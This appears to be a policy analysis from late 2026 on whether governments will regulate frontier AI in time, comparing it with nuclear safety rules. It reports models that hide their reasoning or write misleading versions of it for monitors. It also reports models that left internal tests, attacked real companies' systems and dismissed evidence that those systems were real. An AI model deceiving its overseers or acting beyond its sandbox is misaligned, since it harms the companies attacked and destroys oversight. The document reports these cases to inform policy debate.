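The most useful evidence would be a demonstration that one country can check how another uses its chips. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar for nuclear weapons in 1988, when their scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether their instruments could verify a limit on the size of tests. The treaty setting that limit was signed in 1974 but did not take effect until 1990.

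A similar experiment for AI could use a data centre with 10,000 chips. One team would run ordinary customer work and, in some trials, hide a banned training run among it. The other team would try to find the run without seeing customers' data, while specialists tried to fool the monitoring equipment and steal secrets through it. If inspectors from both countries caught nearly every hidden run and no secrets leaked, it would be hard to argue that nobody can verify an AI agreement. If they kept missing runs, governments would have to choose between inspections as intrusive as those Choussat and Khoja propose and an agreement that rests mostly on trust.

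A second test would trace a random sample of several thousand chips from the factory to their current owners. If investigators could find nearly all of them, a register would be practical. If a tenth had disappeared, there could already be enough missing chips for a large secret project.

Even a perfect count of chips would not stay useful for long if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year. Researchers could measure this improvement by recreating an older model's dangerous abilities, under strict security, with as few chips as possible. If matching a two-year-old model still took thousands of chips, an agreement based on counting them could work for years. If it took a few dozen, the agreement would also have to control research and copies of models, and inspectors have never had to count anything similar.

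## Whether governments are likely to regulate AI in time

An AI regulator could use many of the tools that keep reactors safe, but a government would first have to create that regulator. Step 5 of the argument rests on the assumption that governments that recognise the risks will regulate them. As of late 2026, governments have gone much further in recognising the risks than in regulating them.

### Who recognises the danger

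Most Americans want more regulation of AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October survey of 2,980 people, in which 76 per cent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The share was 86 per cent among Democrats, 68 per cent among Republicans and 73 per cent among people who use AI every day. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll in which 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters polled that month thought AI was developing too quickly.

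These opinions are widespread but not very strong. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation and 12 per cent wanted less. But only 21 per cent put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, while 61 per cent chose the cost of living. So at most about a fifth of Americans both want more regulation and consider AI a priority. A politician who ignores the other supporters of regulation will probably lose few votes over it. But the share who put AI in their top five is growing fast, up from 7 per cent in December 2025.

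People who want "more regulation" may also want different things. When asked for their two biggest concerns, 44 per cent of respondents chose safety and security, a category that ranged from scams to threats to humanity, while 35 per cent chose the economy and 35 per cent chose the effects on society. Someone worried about scams or layoffs might not care whether frontier models need a licence. Opinions about who should regulate AI also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Navigator Research let people choose three bodies they trusted to do it, only 33 per cent chose a new federal agency, while 48 per cent chose independent experts. Yet in another poll, 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026).

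Some of the people who build the most advanced models are more worried than the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some of these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

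Two dozen anonymous sources can't show what thousands of employees think, but many employees have also expressed concern openly. An early list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement calling for the means to slow AI down, included 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

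OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic said it had already delayed a recent model's training so that it could improve security.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while promoting its own work on it to investors, that it weakened its safety policy in February, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September by saying that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry"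 (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

More than 1,000 people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, but they don't agree about what governments should do. They include Nate Soares, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationist movement to speed it up. Their shared distrust of Anthropic is poor evidence of support for any particular law. It didn't deter investors either, and Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Those investors may well believe that AI is dangerous and have invested anyway, since most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

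The most important sceptic is President Trump, who has dismissed warnings about AI as a "HOAX". The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that other Republicans disagree, including the governors of Florida and Utah, who are pursuing state rules. In October a prominent AI scientist argued in the Financial Times that governments should treat AI like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reports that the White House showed little interest in such calls.

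### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2025, a developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has had to test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's training threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, the main bill before the US Congress, so the European law probably covers many of the Claude models that the American bill would miss.

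The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but European legislators postponed most of them to December 2027. AI built into products such as medical devices has until August 2028. Businesses had complained that the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready. That is a reasonable excuse for some delay, and the postponement didn't affect the duties of frontier developers. But it shows that legislators can pass a law early and still delay its requirements.

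The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which is a more serious gap for catastrophic risk. Several leading developers have signed a voluntary code under which they are meant to assess risks before then. The Commission can use the code to judge whether a company is complying with the Act, but the law is much weaker before release than after it.

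China's 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar gap, because they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. Companies that do offer chatbots to the public must register them, assess their security and keep out content that threatens the state. Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated content. The government acknowledged the risk of people losing control of AI in a non-binding framework published that month. Chinese officials have shown that they can regulate AI quickly when they want to control what it says, but not that they would slow down a project they considered important for national power.

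### American states and Washington

In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires outside audits, though the auditors check only whether a company is following its own framework.

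These laws have survived strong opposition. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI rules. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The federal government has no mandatory rules for frontier models. It has a voluntary scheme in which companies can give officials up to 30 days of early access to a new model (Scribner). But in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline, only a few days after Fable's public release (Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). The government lifted its restrictions on Fable on 30 June, around the time it restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*).

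An administration that dislikes AI regulation stopped a leading company's newest products within days. This is strong evidence that governments can act fast enough. It is weaker evidence that they will regulate well, because no law sets out how dangerous a model has to be before officials may restrict it. Without such a threshold, companies can't plan for restrictions, and the public can't tell whether officials acted on evidence or favoured one company over another.

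The FRONTIER Act would make this power more predictable. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill's emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would also limit what a worried administration could do. The bill would require yearly outside audits of developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

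The July version would let officials raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations by rule, but it doesn't mention any power to lower it. If algorithms keep improving, dangerous models will need less computing power, and officials would have to ask Congress for a new law each time they wanted to lower the threshold. This flaw matters more now that Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

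The bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for catastrophic-risk reports, audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The sponsors want a single national standard instead of what Rep. Jay Obernolte's office calls "a patchwork of state regulations". An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whether giving up these state powers is a good trade depends on how strict the national standard is. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes the audits in a June forerunner of the bill as stronger than those in Illinois, because auditors would also judge whether a company's precautions were good enough.

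On 16 October Politico published a rival bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would not have needed a licence, and that the government could have blocked a model only after proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could block a model first and defend the order afterwards, which is safer if a model might do serious damage within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

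Congress has passed none of these proposals. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on another bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Blumenthal had told an earlier hearing that a pause wasn't going to happen, so he at least had become more willing to act.

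### What the midterm elections changed

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* concluded that the elections had favoured candidates who support AI regulation. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found that AI had not seemed to decide many races, but that strong legislation had become much more likely because campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done badly.

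The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the old Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans. There is some chance of getting those votes, since about two-thirds of Republican voters want more regulation and several Republicans are sponsoring bills. Trump might also sign a law that overrides the stricter state rules, something he has long wanted.

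A federal law on transparency, audits and incident reports looks more likely than not within the next two years. A law requiring companies to get a licence before training or using a powerful model looks much less likely, unless something frightens Congress first. The leading House bill does not require a licence, and Democrats who think AI needs rules disagree about which ones.

### Promises instead of laws

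Until governments act, most limits on frontier developers come from their own promises. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Frontier Voices reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made no sense while competitors raced ahead. FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure* quotes the company's argument that pausing while less careful developers carried on "could result in a world that is less safe".

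This reasoning may be correct, but it applied equally well when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, because competition was already intense. But by 2026, the models were much closer to the point where keeping the promise might be expensive. A voluntary commitment is least reliable in this situation, because the company that made it can also drop it.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, makes its caution depend on its rivals. In April 2025 it said it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company has a policy like this, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

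The companies' promises still have some value. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 because of safety incidents, and Anthropic did so after dropping its pledge. Companies have reason to avoid accidents that would embarrass them or drive away customers. But each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume, and neither could make its competitors pause.

State laws have made some AI companies' promises partly binding. Under SB 53, a company must follow its published framework, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore legally drop a promise to pause.

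The nuclear industry's voluntary system worked better because a regulator backed it. When plant owners ignored criticism from the industry's own inspection body, as happened at Peach Bottom, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut the plant down. AI companies share some information about dangers and tests, but no American agency has a comparable legal duty to step in when voluntary sharing fails.

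### The incidents of 2026 as warning shots

Reactor accidents led to some of the most useful nuclear rules, and many people expected AI accidents to lead to AI rules in the same way. Such warnings came in 2026, when the attack on Hugging Face became public in July. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's models had also left internal tests and broken into companies' systems. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four such cases. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. They dismissed evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly.

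The companies reacted quickly. OpenAI paused some training, rewrote its safety rules and added stronger monitoring, according to Scribner. Governments moved more slowly. The text of the FRONTIER Act is dated 22 July, within a week of the news about Hugging Face. But its sponsors had published a draft in early June, so the incident can't have been the original reason for the bill. More bills followed, including one on rogue AI agents in September. By early December, nearly five months after the news, Congress had not passed any of them.

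Five months is a short time for a legislature to act. Governments agreed within five months of Chernobyl to warn each other of nuclear accidents, but they already had an international agency to arrange it. Japan took a year and a half after Fukushima to open a new regulator. If Congress still hasn't acted by the end of 2027, it will be much fairer than it is now to say that it ignored the warning.

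Navigator Research's polls also suggest that the incidents themselves did not alarm the public very much. The share of Americans who put AI among their top five issues rose only from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August, after the first break-ins were public. It then reached 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. In between, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention in the days after he spoke out. The timing doesn't prove that he caused the rise in the polls, and reports of incidents continued in the same months. His resignation may still have affected the public more than the incidents did, because a person giving up a valuable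 job is easier to understand than a badly configured test.

The incidents were also easy to dismiss. Nobody died, the victims were mostly companies, and the developers could describe what had happened as a security mistake they had fixed. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a company might not have to report a harmless escape. The FRONTIER Act's summary has no such condition. Courts may respond sooner than Congress, since people have begun to sue AI companies over losses of control, as Hiscott and Hendrycks note.

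A worse incident would probably produce faster action, but not necessarily better rules. Germany's government reversed its nuclear policy within days of Fukushima, and more people died from coal smoke as a result. Legislators are less likely to make that kind of mistake in an emergency if they have already argued over the details of a bill, which is a good reason to keep working on the FRONTIER Act and competing bills even if none of them can pass yet.

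### How long nuclear regulation took

Governments brought nuclear power under control later than people sometimes remember. AI has no single moment of discovery comparable to the splitting of uranium, so for AI the table starts from the 2012 image-recognition contest that persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously.

| | Nuclear fission | Modern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery or breakthrough | December 1938 | 2012 |
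| First major use | Atomic bombs, August 1945 (7 years) | ChatGPT, November 2022 (10 years) |
| First law made for it | United States, August 1946 (8 years) | China's rules on generative AI, August 2023 (11 years) |
| First broad law on civilian safety | United States, 1954 (16 years) | European Union, August 2024 (12 years) |
| Independent American safety regulator | January 1975 (36 years) | None after 14 years |

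Lawmakers have responded to AI at least as quickly as they did to fission. China's rules on generative AI took effect nine months after ChatGPT appeared, while the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 dealt mainly with secrecy and government ownership and said little about safety. The United States did not have a nuclear regulator whose only job was safety until 17 years after its first full-scale nuclear power plant opened in December 1957. An equal delay after ChatGPT's release would last until late 2039.

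The United States could wait to regulate nuclear power because reactors spread slowly. Companies needed years to build each one, so officials could learn from the early plants while there were still only a few. AI companies can release a new model every few months and give it to millions of people on the same day.

The risk from delay depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous enough to need strict rules. Suppose the chance of reaching that point is 20 per cent each year. The chance that the danger arrives before effective rules do is then 20 per cent if the rules take one year, 49 per cent if they take three (1 − 0.8^3), and 98 per cent if they take 17. Someone who puts the yearly chance at 2 per cent gets only 6 per cent for the three-year wait, and so has much less reason to worry about it. Much of the disagreement about whether governments are too slow comes from different estimates of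 this yearly chance.

A wait of about two years is quite plausible even if Congress cooperates, and would mean a 36 per cent chance at the higher rate. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in mid-2027, officials would have 180 days to write the main rules, including those for licensing private inspectors. The inspectors would then have to apply, hire experts and learn how each company works. Thorough inspections might begin in late 2028. By then, better algorithms may have brought models as capable as today's largest well below the bill's threshold.

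Governments could shorten the wait by building up an agency before they give it new powers. Transformer notes that the June forerunner would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, $100 million a year. That is about a tenth of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget. Anthropic alone spends around $40 billion a year on computing at its latest rate, 400 times the office's proposed funding. An inspector doesn't need to match a company's spending, but an office of that size would struggle to repeat the company's most important tests.

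On present evidence, governments will probably regulate AI, but only the lighter rules are likely to be in place within two or three years. The table compares the conditions that helped nuclear regulators with those an American AI regulator would face.

| Condition | Nuclear reactors | Frontier AI in December 2026 | How far AI meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed danger | Everyone wanted to prevent a meltdown, though they disputed the odds | Most of the public and many developers are worried, but experts disagree about extinction and President Trump calls the warnings a hoax | Partly |
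| Few producers | A few manufacturers and several dozen American sites | A handful of leading companies, mostly in the United States and China, with others able to follow as costs fall | Mostly, for now |
| Measurable risk | Engineers can estimate it from the failure rates of parts, with large errors for rare events | Tests can measure common failures, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a catastrophe | Poorly |
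| Competent agency | A specialist regulator with inspectors at every plant, though only after 1975 | A small federal testing office with no power to license models or demand access | Poorly |
| Political majority | Broad support for civilian nuclear power in 1954, and for a separate regulator by 1974 | Large majorities want more regulation, but few voters make it a priority and a bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote | Partly, and improving |
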